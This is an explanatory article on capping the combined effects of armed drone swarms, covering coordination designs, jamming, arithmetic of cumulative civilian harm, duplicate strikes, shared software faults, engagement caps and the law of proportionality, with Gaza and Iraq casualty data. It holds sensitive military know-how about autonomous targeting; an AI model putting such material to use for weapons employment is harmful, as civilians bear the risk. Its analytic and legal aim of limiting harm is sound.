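# Limits on the total effects of a drone swarm: how to set, divide, enforce and test them

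## Drone swarms, engagements and limits on total effect

A drone swarm is a group of drones that adjust to one another through shared information and act towards one goal. Armed forces want swarms because one operator can direct many cheap aircraft at once and the group can carry on after losing some of them. The commander of an armed swarm may want to cap how many munitions the whole group releases, how many civilians it puts at risk, or how many strikes fall on one neighbourhood. A collective limit is a cap of this kind on the combined effects of all drones in a mission, area or period. Armed swarms raise a control problem that single drones do not, because a swarm can exceed its collective limit even when every drone obeys the rules in its own software.

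Arms control offers little help in limiting a swarm's total effects. Most treaties aim at individual weapons, as Verbruggen observed in *Drone swarms* (2021), while the harm from a swarm comes from how its units act together. In *Swarm Robotics* (2020), an overview for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for relating the rules inside each robot to the group's behaviour. Few researchers have written specifically about limits on the total effects of armed swarms, and most of the usable theory comes from distributed computing, where engineers count payments or server requests rather than strikes.

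### What counts as a swarm

Experts have not agreed on a definition of "swarm". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm as a set of robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. Size plays little part in this definition. Some experts count two robots as a swarm, while others require at least forty.

Drones count as a swarm when they exchange information and act on it. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an opinion piece on a Ukrainian military news site, describes a hundred drones that take off together and fly pre-programmed routes as a large salvo. It places them much closer to a swarm if they pass information to each other and redistribute targets after losses. Groups that fly synchronised plans without communicating fall in between, and an observer on the ground may not be able to tell them from a swarm. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggested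 the name "proto-swarm" for an attack by many systems at once without internal coordination. The 1,218 drones in the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm in this sense, since an external computer commanded each of them.

The distinction between a salvo and a swarm affects when the total effect can be known. The planner of a salvo fixes every route and target before launch, and can add up the expected effects in advance. With a swarm, some of these details are settled after launch. In one arrangement that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, a human operator chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack it, and the drones then coordinate to select which of them will strike, based on distance and payload. If the operator has authorised an area or a class of targets instead of a single target, the number of strikes may not be settled until the mission ends.

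### Central, leader-based and decentralised coordination

Under central control, one controller receives the operator's command and gives each drone its own task. The drones do not coordinate with each other directly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, except that in a swarm the controller is normally one of the robots. Because every task passes through the controller, it can in principle keep the running total, which is a drone's or command post's count of how much of the collective limit has been used. But an enemy who destroys the controller can cripple the whole swarm unless another drone takes over. The replacement could be, for example, the drone with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, but it must have the right equipment.

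In leader-based control, also called hierarchical control, the operator commands several squad leaders, which pass instructions to the drones in their squads. This makes a broken link less disruptive, but commands take longer to reach every drone as the swarm grows, and the arrangement is said to work best in small groups. Each leader has information about its own squad, so a figure for the whole swarm is available only if the leaders combine their information.

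Decentralised swarms have no leader. The operator broadcasts a command to the group, and the drones divide the work among themselves. They may vote, or run an auction in which each drone reports how well placed it is for a task and the best-placed one takes it. They may also send no messages, with each drone reacting to what its neighbours do, as fish in a school do. Engineers call this emergent coordination, and its results are very hard to predict.

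In Verbruggen's 2019 comparison, decentralised swarms are better at growing in size, surviving losses and working over limited communication links, while centralised swarms find acceptable solutions faster and behave more predictably. The most important difference for setting a collective limit is that each unit in a decentralised swarm acts on local information, whereas a limit on total effect applies to the whole swarm. Actual designs often mix these forms. For example, a swarm might share data by consensus while following a leader along its route. A commander therefore cannot tell from a system's label where the total is counted, or whether it is counted at all.

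### Jamming, distance and lost messages

Apart from mutual observation, all of these arrangements depend on messages, mostly sent by radio, which is unreliable in war. A jammer transmits noise on the drones' frequencies until their receivers can no longer pick out the signal. A jammer near the drone has an advantage over a distant command post, because the power of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. A drone that doubles its distance from the command post receives a quarter of the power. Hills and buildings weaken the link further. Small, cheap drones cannot easily carry stronger radios, because their size and price limit both energy and communication equipment, as Verbruggen noted in 2021. The operator's messages also compete for bandwidth with messages between drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add the risks of spoofing (sending false signals) and hijacking, and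 point out that military links drop out even when nobody attacks them.

The outcome may be a few late messages or a network split, in which groups of drones cannot reach each other. Drones on one side of a split cannot tell whether those on the other side are still flying, have crashed, or are striking targets.

Developers build swarms to keep working through disruption. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026), written by developers of such software, describes systems that navigate and divide tasks despite jamming and disrupted communications. This helps the mission, but it also means that drones may go on striking after they have stopped receiving each other's counts.

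### Swarms in use by late 2026

In 2019 Verbruggen placed operational military swarms a few decades away, and in early 2021 still found no true swarm on any battlefield. But by the summer of 2026 Ukraine was using small ones in combat. Militarnyi describes Swarmer's Styx system, in which the operator sets the mission and the target area. The drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles, change their routes and respond to losses without waiting for a human command at each step. Militarnyi mentions three, eight or even twenty-five drones working together. Russia launches hundreds of Shahed attack drones at a time, but generally on assigned routes, and Militarnyi knows of no public evidence that they divide targets among themselves in flight. On this account, neither side had yet combined coordination with large numbers.

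Fink and Westlake give a much bigger figure, saying that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. They have a stake in the technology, and the missions they count may not all have involved several drones coordinating a strike. In the practice they describe, an operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage.

Drone groups also do unarmed work, such as carrying cargo. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) reports that one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The software plans collision-free routes for a whole group, the drones fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each one only in the last minutes.

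The United States is still building up its autonomous forces. It announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In November the Pentagon advanced a software programme that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The department will publish the results of the programme's industry trial only after it ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

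InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration in Maryland in which one operator for the company Auterion sent five small quadcopters against a Cold War tank. The operator marked five separate patches on the tank in the image from the lead drone's camera, then pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked on to its patch, and hit the tank one after another. They carried chalk charges instead of explosives.

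Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call swarming "not yet a fully mature class of technology". That seems fair, because swarming works with a couple of dozen drones but there is no public record of it working with ten times as many.

### Engagements, per-drone rules and collective limits

A limit on strikes needs a unit to count. An engagement is one use of force by one drone against one target, counted from the decision to release a munition. Where the drone is itself the munition, that is the decision to send it on its final approach. The Maryland demonstration, which used drones of this kind, therefore consisted of five engagements, although there was one tank and one press of a button. Because counting starts at the decision, a miss uses up part of the limit, and so does a strike whose outcome nobody learns.

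A per-drone rule is a constraint that a drone can check from its own position, sensors, munitions and instructions. Planners already work with such rules. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that when the US Air Force began to test Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, it asked for a flight plan for each one. No such plans existed because the drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to assign a box of airspace instead. A box works well as a per-drone rule because the swarm stays inside it if each drone does.

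Under a limit on total effect, whether a seventeenth strike is acceptable depends on the sixteen before it, all of which other drones may have made. A drone cannot tell from its own sensors and stores whether its next strike is within the limit, unless the commander has given it a share in advance, meaning a part of the collective limit that only it may use.

Collective limits fall into three kinds:

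- limits on totals, which cap the munitions released or the engagements made;
- limits on total civilian harm, which cap the sum of the harm forecast for all strikes;
- limits on density, which cap the engagements within an area of a given size over a given time.

Each type of limit on a swarm's total effect requires different information. A limit on engagements requires only a count. A density limit also requires the place and time of each engagement, and a limit on civilian harm requires a forecast of the harm from each strike, which may be wrong.

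That forecast is the expected civilian harm, the average number of civilian casualties predicted for a strike. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies each possible number of casualties by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a strike has an 80% chance of harming no civilian, a 10% chance of causing one casualty and a 10% chance of causing two. Its expected civilian harm is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. Two such strikes together have an expected harm of 0.6, because averages add.

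The expected number of casualties does not show how the risk is spread. It is 0.5 for both an even chance of one casualty and a 5% chance of ten. It also does not determine whether a strike is lawful, because the legal rule of proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against the military advantage of the attack.

### An invented example with twenty drones

The example that follows is invented. Its numbers come from no armed force and are not a norm for any mission.

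A commander sends out twenty drones with two munitions each, and each engagement uses one munition. Under the per-drone rule, a drone may strike only if the strike's expected civilian harm is at most 0.5. The commander also sets three collective limits for the mission: at most 6 in total expected civilian harm, at most 16 engagements, and at most 3 engagements within any circle of 500-metre radius in any hour.

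Under the per-drone rule alone, the swarm may release everything it carries, which is 20 × 2 = 40 strikes. If each strike is exactly at the threshold, the total expected civilian harm is 40 × 0.5 = 20.

| Quantity | Most that the per-drone rule alone permits | Collective limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected civilian harm | 20 | 6 |
| Engagements | 40 | 16 |
| Engagements within any circle of 500 m radius in any hour | 40 | 3 |

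The overshoot is the amount by which a swarm exceeds its collective limit. Here it could reach 14 in expected civilian harm and 24 in engagements without any drone breaking its rule. The per-drone rule would also allow all forty strikes to fall within one hour on the same patch of about 0.8 square kilometres, which is the extreme case in the last row of the table.

Which limit the swarm reaches first depends on how much harm its strikes are expected to cause and how concentrated they are. If each strike has an expected civilian harm of 0.5, twelve strikes use up the allowance of 6, and the swarm can use its remaining four engagements only for strikes with no expected harm. At an average of 0.375, both allowances run out on the sixteenth strike. At a lower average, the engagements run out first. The density limit can stop a strike much earlier than either. After three strikes in one circle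 at 0.2 each, the swarm has used a tenth of its harm allowance and fewer than a fifth of its engagements, but it may not strike there again until the hour has passed.

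## What goes wrong when only each drone is limited

Per-drone rules leave a swarm open to failures that no single drone can detect. Small harms can add up over many strikes, several drones can hit the same target, and the same software fault can occur in every drone. There seems to be no public case of a drone swarm exceeding a collective limit. This is weak reassurance, because armed forces seldom publish their limits, the swarms in combat are still small, and operators often confirm the targets. The evidence for these failures comes from arithmetic, from a bombing campaign that people directed, and from faults in other complex systems.

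### Harm that adds up

In the twenty-drone example, strikes that each pass the per-drone threshold of 0.5 can together reach an expected civilian harm of 20, against a limit of 6. Halving the threshold would still allow a total of 10. To guarantee the limit with forty munitions, the commander would have to lower the threshold to 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15. The swarm would then have to pass up every strike at 0.3 or 0.5, even on a mission with only two targets. A collective limit allows strikes at 0.5 as long as the total stays within 6.

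Software agents that share a budget can overspend it in the same way, through purchases that each look affordable. When strikes come at a high pace, as they did in Gaza in 2023, their total effect can grow very large.

### The daily cap in Gaza

The clearest public case of an armed force removing a cumulative limit involves human officers rather than a swarm. In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation of Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. It reported that an order issued on the afternoon of the attack let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, on a much wider range of targets than before. An order dated 8 October allowed strikes to "cumulatively endanger up to 500 civilians each day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Times Report on IDF's Lack of Civilian Protections in Gaza*. According to the Times, the military lifted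 this daily cap two days later. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* also relays the finding that the military removed the cap.

The limit of 20 civilians per strike was new as a standard. Al-Quds' summary of the investigation, *New York Times* (2024), lists four levels of permitted civilian risk in Israeli protocol: zero, five, ten and twenty. According to The Jerusalem Post, officers could previously risk up to five civilians and, rarely, ten.

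If every strike had reached the ceiling of 20, the daily cap of 500 would have stopped the bombing after 25 strikes. On 10 November the Israeli Air Force posted that more than 15,000 targets had been attacked, which Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, converted to about 430 a day. At that pace, the ceiling of 20 per target would have allowed officers to put about 8,600 civilians at risk each day (430 × 20), while the daily cap would have held the average to just over one civilian per target. These figures show what each rule would have permitted, not what happened. Many strikes must have been well below the ceiling, and senior commanders approved a few that put more than 100 civilians at risk.

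The Israeli military fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the campaign, more than in the next eight months combined, according to Al-Quds and Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7*. After the first week, the military said it had dropped 6,000 bombs, or more than 850 a day.

*Patterns of harm analysis*, by Airwars, a group that compiles casualty records from public sources, covers 606 incidents between 7 and 31 October 2023. At least 5,139 civilians died in them, including at least 420 on the worst day. Incidents with 20 or more deaths account for 2,146 of these deaths, and smaller incidents for the other 2,993, about 58%. Even with perfect forecasts and strict obedience, a ceiling of 20 deaths per incident would have allowed the incidents that killed most of these people. The 58% is approximate because the death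 counts are minimums and one incident may include several strikes.

The pattern was different in Iraq in March 2017, previously the deadliest month Airwars had recorded. Incidents with at least 20 deaths accounted for 1,075 of at least 1,470 civilians killed, or nearly three quarters. A strict per-strike ceiling can prevent much of the harm in a campaign like this. It can prevent less when the harm comes from many smaller strikes, as it probably would with a swarm of small drones.

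None of this measures the effect of lifting the daily cap in Gaza, because other rules changed at almost the same time. The per-strike ceiling rose and the range of targets widened. The military also fired fewer warning shots, and bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90% of its munitions in the first two weeks. Large incidents became more common, as expected after a rise in the per-strike ceiling. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* repeats the Times's count of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times the number in any comparable period in Airwars' records. The daily cap was also in force too briefly to provide a baseline.

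The death counts also cannot show whether the bombing would have reached the cap of 500, because the cap applied to civilians put at risk, and not everyone at risk dies. The minimum count for the worst day was 420 deaths, and Airwars still had about 200 incidents from those weeks to publish.

In a reply to the Times, the Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces had used lawful means and methods throughout. It said the conflict was hardly comparable to others, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnels under Gaza. The Times drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. It also found that the military tightened some rules from November 2023 and halved the number of civilians that officers could risk in attacks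 on low-level targets. Whether the law requires a commander to add up harm across strikes is a separate question.

### Several drones, one target

A swarm can also waste its collective limit on a target it has already destroyed. Suppose five drones find the same vehicle at almost the same moment, while a jammer blocks messages between them. Each drone has an 80% chance of destroying the vehicle, and each strike has an expected civilian harm of 0.4. All five strikes pass the per-drone rule, so all five drones attack.

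If hits and misses are independent, the first strike gives an 80% chance of destroying the vehicle and the second raises it to 96%. The fifth raises it from 99.84% to 99.97%, a gain of about an eighth of a percentage point. But the fifth drone's check used the full 80% as the benefit of its strike, because the drone had no information about the other four. Together the five strikes carry an expected civilian harm of 2.0, a third of the mission's allowance. They also use five of the sixteen engagements and exceed the density limit of three.

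The sum of 2.0 is uncertain. The real harm could be lower if the first explosion scatters the people nearby, or higher if others run in to help the wounded. A drone with no record of the earlier strikes cannot account for either effect.

The same problem can occur without jamming. If a message takes two seconds to arrive, another drone can commit to the same target in that time. Two drones can also record one vehicle at slightly different positions and list it as two targets, even when every message gets through.

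Some repeat strikes are deliberate. In a Maryland demonstration described by InternetUA, Auterion sent five drones against one tank, which a blanket ban on second strikes would have ruled out. A more workable rule would let the operator set the number of hits for each target and require the swarm to count hits towards that number.

The count may also need to cover weapons outside the swarm. *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone*, a 2021 Defense One article by the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn, describes what he calls the first use of a true swarm in combat. In May 2021, a small number of Israeli drones coordinated their searches over Gaza as part of an operation that also used mortars and ground-based missiles and reportedly struck dozens of targets. Kallenborn saw no indication that the drones themselves decided whom to kill. Counting only the drones' munitions in such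 an operation would miss most of the force used, and a mortar crew could fire at a target that a drone had already hit.

There also seems to be no well-documented public case of a swarm striking a target twice by accident. Outsiders would struggle to recognise one, because five craters around a vehicle look much the same whether the operator intended five hits or one.

### One fault in every drone

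Drones in a swarm usually run the same software, which changes how their errors add up. Suppose the twenty drones make all forty engagements their munitions allow, and each engagement has a 2% chance of misidentification, where the drone strikes something other than what the commander intended. The expected number of errors is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8.

Whether the errors are linked affects the chance of a disaster but not that average. If they are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of exactly k errors in forty engagements is C(40, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(40 − k). Summing this over five or more errors gives about 0.1%, or roughly one mission in 850.

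Suppose instead that one fault causes all the errors, and that 2% of missions meet the conditions that trigger it, such as an unusual kind of vehicle or a certain angle of sunlight. All forty strikes hit the wrong thing in those missions and none do in the rest, so the average is still 0.8 wrong strikes per mission.

Real systems probably fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table assumes that a shared fault, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any mission, causes half of the expected errors, and that the rest are independent.

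| How the errors arise | Expected errors | No errors | Five or more errors | All forty wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8 | 45% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| Half from a shared fault | 0.8 | 66% | 1% | 1% |
| All from a shared fault | 0.8 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

Even in the middle case, missions with five or more errors are over eight times as common as when errors are independent. A good record does little to rule out this risk, because a swarm whose errors all come from one shared fault has a 55% chance of flying thirty missions in a row without an error.

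The case for treating shared faults as a separate danger goes back at least to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre argued that people make mistakes in different ways, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at once. But if machines are identical, a flaw in one is likely to exist in all.

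His real example is a group of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. The jets had pilots and attacked nothing by mistake, so the case shows only that identical software can fail in several aircraft at once.

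Such flaws are hard to remove. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rates, a program of a million lines would contain 100 to 500 errors. Most would never cause a wrong strike, but every drone would contain the ones that could.

Asking a second drone to confirm the target may not help if both use the same image-recognition model. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which neural networks were shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, and labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but two copies of one model that receive similar images will still tend to make the same mistake. A per-drone rule that requires high confidence would not prevent this. An enemy can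 exploit the weakness, because a decoy that fools one drone is likely to fool the others. Since the enemy chooses where the decoys go, the 2% is no longer a matter of chance.

Strikes can also share an error in the forecast of civilian harm. According to Reuters, the Times found that the Israeli military in Gaza often relied on a crude statistical model based mainly on estimates of mobile phone use. Al-Quds adds that these estimates covered a broader neighbourhood, whereas in earlier campaigns the military had commonly kept the specific building under intensive surveillance. If such a model underestimates the number of people in a district, it does so for every strike there, so each strike passes its check too easily and the running total is too low.

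### How an engagement cap limits the damage

With the collective limit of 16 engagements in place, the shared fault still occurs in 2% of missions, but it can cause at most 16 wrong strikes instead of 40. The expected number of wrong strikes per mission falls from 0.8 to 0.32, only because the swarm strikes less often. If the fault appears after ten correct strikes, it can cause at most six wrong ones.

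Scharre's report contains the general argument for such a cap. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do by malfunctioning before a person could correct it. This depends on how dangerous each use is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. For weapons of the same type, he adds an aggregate damage potential, which covers all those operating at one time.

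He illustrates the idea with weapons that attack radars. The Harpy is a munition that can search a wide area for over two and a half hours and then destroys itself on the radar it finds. If its targeting fails, it hits at most one wrong target. A reusable autonomous drone with the same fault and several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. But forty Harpies in the air with one shared fault can make as many wrong strikes in total as one drone with forty missiles. A limit of one strike per drone does not prevent this, because every single-use drone already meets it.

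A simplified version of Scharre's idea puts a ceiling on the number of wrong engagements:

wrong engagements ≤ the smallest of M, r × T and C

Here M is the number of munitions the swarm carries, r is the number of engagements it makes per minute, T is the number of minutes from the first wrong strike until someone stops the swarm, and C is the cap. Suppose M is 40, r is 2 and C is 16. If an operator stops the swarm within three minutes, it makes at most about six wrong strikes, and the cap makes no difference. If stopping it takes 15 minutes, it could make 30 wrong strikes without the cap and 16 with it. If jamming cuts the link for the rest of the mission, the swarm may use all 40 munitions unless the cap stops it first.

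T can be long even when people are watching. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which Scharre discusses, the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Someone supervising twenty drones also has to divide their attention. Defense One mentions a 2008 study in which a single operator could handle only four drones before the mission suffered significantly. Software now does much of the flying, but a person still needs time to notice that a strike was wrong and work out why.

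Scharre relies heavily on people who can intervene between engagements. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement process, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. A cap on engagements fits either view, because the commander uses judgement to set it before launch and it limits the damage when nobody can intervene.

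A cap on total expected civilian harm protects much less well against misidentification than a cap on the number of engagements. If a drone misidentifies a full bus as an army lorry, it may record an expected civilian harm of 0.1 for a strike that kills thirty people. The running total barely rises, so the swarm carries on. A count of engagements rises by one however the drone classified its target.

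The engagement count has two weaknesses. A fault that also disables the counter removes the protection, so the counter should share as little software as possible with the targeting system. The cap also covers only one mission, so if the swarm takes off again before anyone has examined the results, the same fault can spoil another sixteen engagements.

### When a mission needs a collective limit

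A commander can first calculate the most harm that the per-drone rules allow. If four drones carry one munition each, and each strike is limited to an expected civilian harm of 0.5, the total expected harm is at most 2. A commander who would accept a total of 6 doesn't need a separate limit on total harm for these drones. But a shared fault could cause four wrong strikes, so the commander should also consider whether that many would be tolerable. If not, the simplest remedy may be to load fewer munitions, which works without any communication.

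A limit on total effects matters more when the swarm carries more munitions or may spend longer out of contact. It also matters more when many targets are close together, because duplicate strikes and overlapping harm become more likely. An operator who examines and approves every engagement can keep the running total themselves, if the pace leaves time for a real decision.

A cap also has military drawbacks. In the twenty-drone example, it leaves at least 24 of the 40 munitions unused, and the swarm may have to stop while lawful targets remain. If the drones are protecting troops under attack, stopping could lead to deaths on the commander's own side. The commander has to weigh that loss against a small chance of many wrong strikes. The average number of errors doesn't help in judging that chance, because it is 0.8 in every row of the table.

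## Which strikes the law counts together

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage separately for each attack. If all forty strikes that the twenty drones could make count as one attack, their commander must weigh the combined harm, but if each strike is a separate attack, the total may not matter legally. No court seems to have ruled on this for a swarm, so the answer has to come from rules that states wrote long before swarms existed.

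### The rule of proportionality

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, was the first to codify the rule of proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on attacks must not launch one that would fail this test, and must cancel or suspend one already under way if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive.

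In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Gillard (2018) assumes that this wording matches customary law. Customary law also binds states that never joined the Protocol, and the rule applies in civil wars as well.

Both the advantage and the harm are forecasts. The advantage must be military and result directly from the attack. A planner may not count political gains or damage to civilian morale, and should give less weight to an advantage that is unlikely to occur. The harm can be indirect. If bombing a power station stops a water purification plant, the foreseeable deaths from disease count too.

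Gillard points out that neither forecast is an exact number. A strike can meet the threshold of 0.5 in the twenty-drone example and still be unlawful, for instance because the target has almost no military value.

### What makes several strikes one attack

Article 49(1) of the Protocol counts any act of violence against the enemy as an attack, even one committed in defence. Read literally, this makes every engagement an attack. But ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the Protocol that the advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack "as a whole", not only of isolated parts. The United States and Israel, which are not parties, have made similar statements.

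Lawyers agree that an attack in this sense is more than a single strike but less than a whole military campaign, as Gillard wrote in *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments* (2018). Her Chatham House paper allows an exception: a single strike can be the whole attack if its advantage does not depend on anything else, as when a sniper acts alone. If the advantage depends partly or wholly on other acts, the planner has to assess the larger operation.

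Her example is a set of anti-aircraft sites. Destroying one may achieve little while the others can still shoot down aircraft, so the strikes on all of them should be counted together. She also cites the diversionary attacks around Calais in the Second World War, which drew German forces away from the Normandy landings. Nobody could judge the value of those attacks without also considering the landings.

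The states' declarations mention only the advantage. Gillard argues that the harm must be totalled over the same strikes as the advantage, since otherwise the comparison makes no sense. Suppose four strikes together open a route for aircraft, and each has an expected civilian harm of 2. An attacker who compares each strike's harm with the full value of the open route counts that value four times. The correct comparison is between the total expected harm of 8 and the value of the one route.

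An attacker must also count military advantage and civilian harm over the same period. If it counts the months in which unexploded cluster munitions will keep enemy troops out of an area, it must also count the danger to civilians in those months.

Grouping strikes affects only the proportionality test. Each strike must still be aimed at a military objective, however valuable the operation it belongs to.

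### One swarm, different groupings

Gillard did not write her test for swarms, but it can be applied to them. Drone strikes count as one attack if the advantage of one strike depends on the others. Launch time and shared software do not settle the question. The same twenty drones could therefore carry out one attack on one day and a dozen separate attacks on another.

| Mission | Strikes to weigh together |
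|---|---|
| Five drones hit the same vehicle | All five, against the advantage of destroying one vehicle |
| Twelve drones hit six air-defence sites to open a route for aircraft | All twelve, against the advantage of the open route |
| The swarm searches a district and hits any army lorry it finds | Probably the strikes on each lorry separately, unless losing all the lorries has a further effect, such as cutting off a garrison |

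The first row matches the jamming example, in which each drone checked only its own strike. Under Gillard's test, the commander would have to compare the total expected harm of 2.0 with the loss of one vehicle, so the law already requires some adding up in a case where per-drone checks fail badly. Because the duty falls on the people who plan the attack, a commander who expects jamming should include duplicate strikes in the forecast.

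The third row is harder to classify. Gillard takes her approach from a legal commentary by Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who describe an attack as the coordinated violence of a specific military formation in a specific operation. A swarm fits that description almost by definition, so the whole search of the district would be one attack. The dependence test would split the search into separate attacks, because destroying one lorry is worth about the same whether or not the swarm finds another.

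The dependence test seems the better guide here, because drones may coordinate only to avoid collisions or save battery power, which does not make the value of one target depend on another. But an attacker can abuse the choice by picking the more convenient grouping after the event. Commanders can reduce that risk by recording before launch which strikes they regard as one attack, and why.

### The case for separate assessment

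Judging each attack separately leaves the decision with someone who can know the facts. An officer who approves a strike can study the target and the buildings around it, but may not know what another unit is doing across the city. Separate assessment also makes the law more predictable, since under a cumulative rule a strike could become unlawful because of what other units had done that morning.

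Gillard makes the related point that, if independent attacks count together, a series could break the rule of proportionality even though no attack in it would do so alone. She finds this counter-intuitive and sees little, if any, support for it.

The argument from knowledge is weaker for a swarm than for separate units, because the drones have one commander and share information. Someone can therefore often know the total, at least while the links work. The argument from predictability still holds, although a collective limit is also predictable if the commander sets it before launch.

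### Judging a swarm when the commander releases it

Mike Pollard, a legal scholar, would judge the swarm as a unit. In *Regulating armed swarms under international law* (2024), he argues that a swarm can count as a bombardment when a treaty is read in good faith and its words are given their ordinary meaning, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires. He judges each deployment at the moment a military decision-maker authorises it, and concludes that a significant number of autonomous swarm deployments would be unlawful under Article 51(5)(b).

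Pollard's main worry is a swarm in a city with orders to attack people who match a description, such as all men of military age. He accepts that a swarm which attacks only enemy tanks might, on the face of it, respect the distinction between soldiers and civilians. In an earlier conference paper, *Regulating armed drone swarms under international law* (2023), he conceded that the argument could not support a complete ban, but thought it could restrict deployments considerably.

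The most persuasive part of Pollard's approach is its choice of moment. If a swarm selects its own targets and loses contact after launch, the release may be the last point at which a person can weigh anything. At that point the commander does not know which targets the swarm will find, so can judge only what the order allows it to do. In the twenty-drone example, the collective limits cut the total expected civilian harm that the order allows from 20 to 6. Under this approach, a collective limit would therefore make a deployment easier to justify.

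The legal test concerns expected harm, though, not the most harm an order permits. If earlier missions of the same kind averaged ten strikes with an expected harm of 0.2 each, the commander could reasonably expect a total of about 2, with or without a cap. The cap matters more when there is no such record, as on a swarm's first mission in an unfamiliar city.

The word "bombardment" is less convincing. The Protocol uses it in the neighbouring Article 51(5)(a), which bans bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. A swarm that finds individual vehicles and hits them one by one does not do this. Pollard's choice of moment also fits poorly where people keep making decisions after launch, as in the Ukrainian practice of having an operator confirm each target. The duty to suspend an attack applies after launch, so a sound judgement at the start cannot excuse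 a commander who later learns that the harm will be excessive and could still stop the swarm.

### Harm that builds up over a conflict

Other lawyers would count strikes from more than one mission together. In January 2000, in the Kupreškić case, a trial chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that repeated attacks, each in a grey area between lawful and unlawful, might conflict with international law because of their cumulative effect. Five months later, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor objected that the "mere cumulation" of lawful attacks could not in itself amount to a crime.

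The committee's reply does not fully answer the chamber. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall advantage. A commander can therefore break the rule of proportionality without committing a crime. The committee also spoke of attacks that had all been found lawful, whereas the chamber was concerned with ones whose lawfulness was in doubt.

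Interest in the idea has grown since then. Diamond and van Benthem (2026), in *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*, trace the recent debate to an article by Noam Lubell and Amichai Cohen, *Strategic Proportionality* (2020). Strategic proportionality means weighing a war's overall harm against its strategic aims while the war is going on. It would fill a gap between the law on starting a war and the law on individual attacks. Lubell and Cohen drew on both bodies of law and discussed whether states need new rules.

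The argument rests largely on long wars in which one population is attacked repeatedly. In *Cumulative Civilian Harm in Gaza* (Just Security, 2025), the law professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin argues that the existing rules developed around one-off decisions and did not anticipate an army that strikes the same people again and again. A family that has already fled three times may be less safe with each new move, and she calls on commanders to take the earlier harm into account in every further decision about that population.

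The ordinary test already requires part of this. If earlier strikes have closed the only hospital or driven hundreds of people into one school, the expected civilian harm from the next strike nearby is higher, and the planner must use the higher figure. The proposal goes further by also counting earlier harm that does not change the forecast. Ten deaths last week would count against a strike today even if they made nobody more vulnerable to it. Existing law offers much less support for counting such deaths.

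Article 57(1) may provide a firmer basis for considering total effects. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, which include more than attacks. Some lawyers regard this as a general principle that is put into practice only through the detailed rules. Diamond and van Benthem consider it a separate duty, because the article uses the word "shall" and would otherwise add nothing to the rules that follow it. They argue that armed forces must therefore consider the cumulative effects of their actions and try to reduce them. They write about mental harm, which a series of attacks on one area can cause even if no single attack would.

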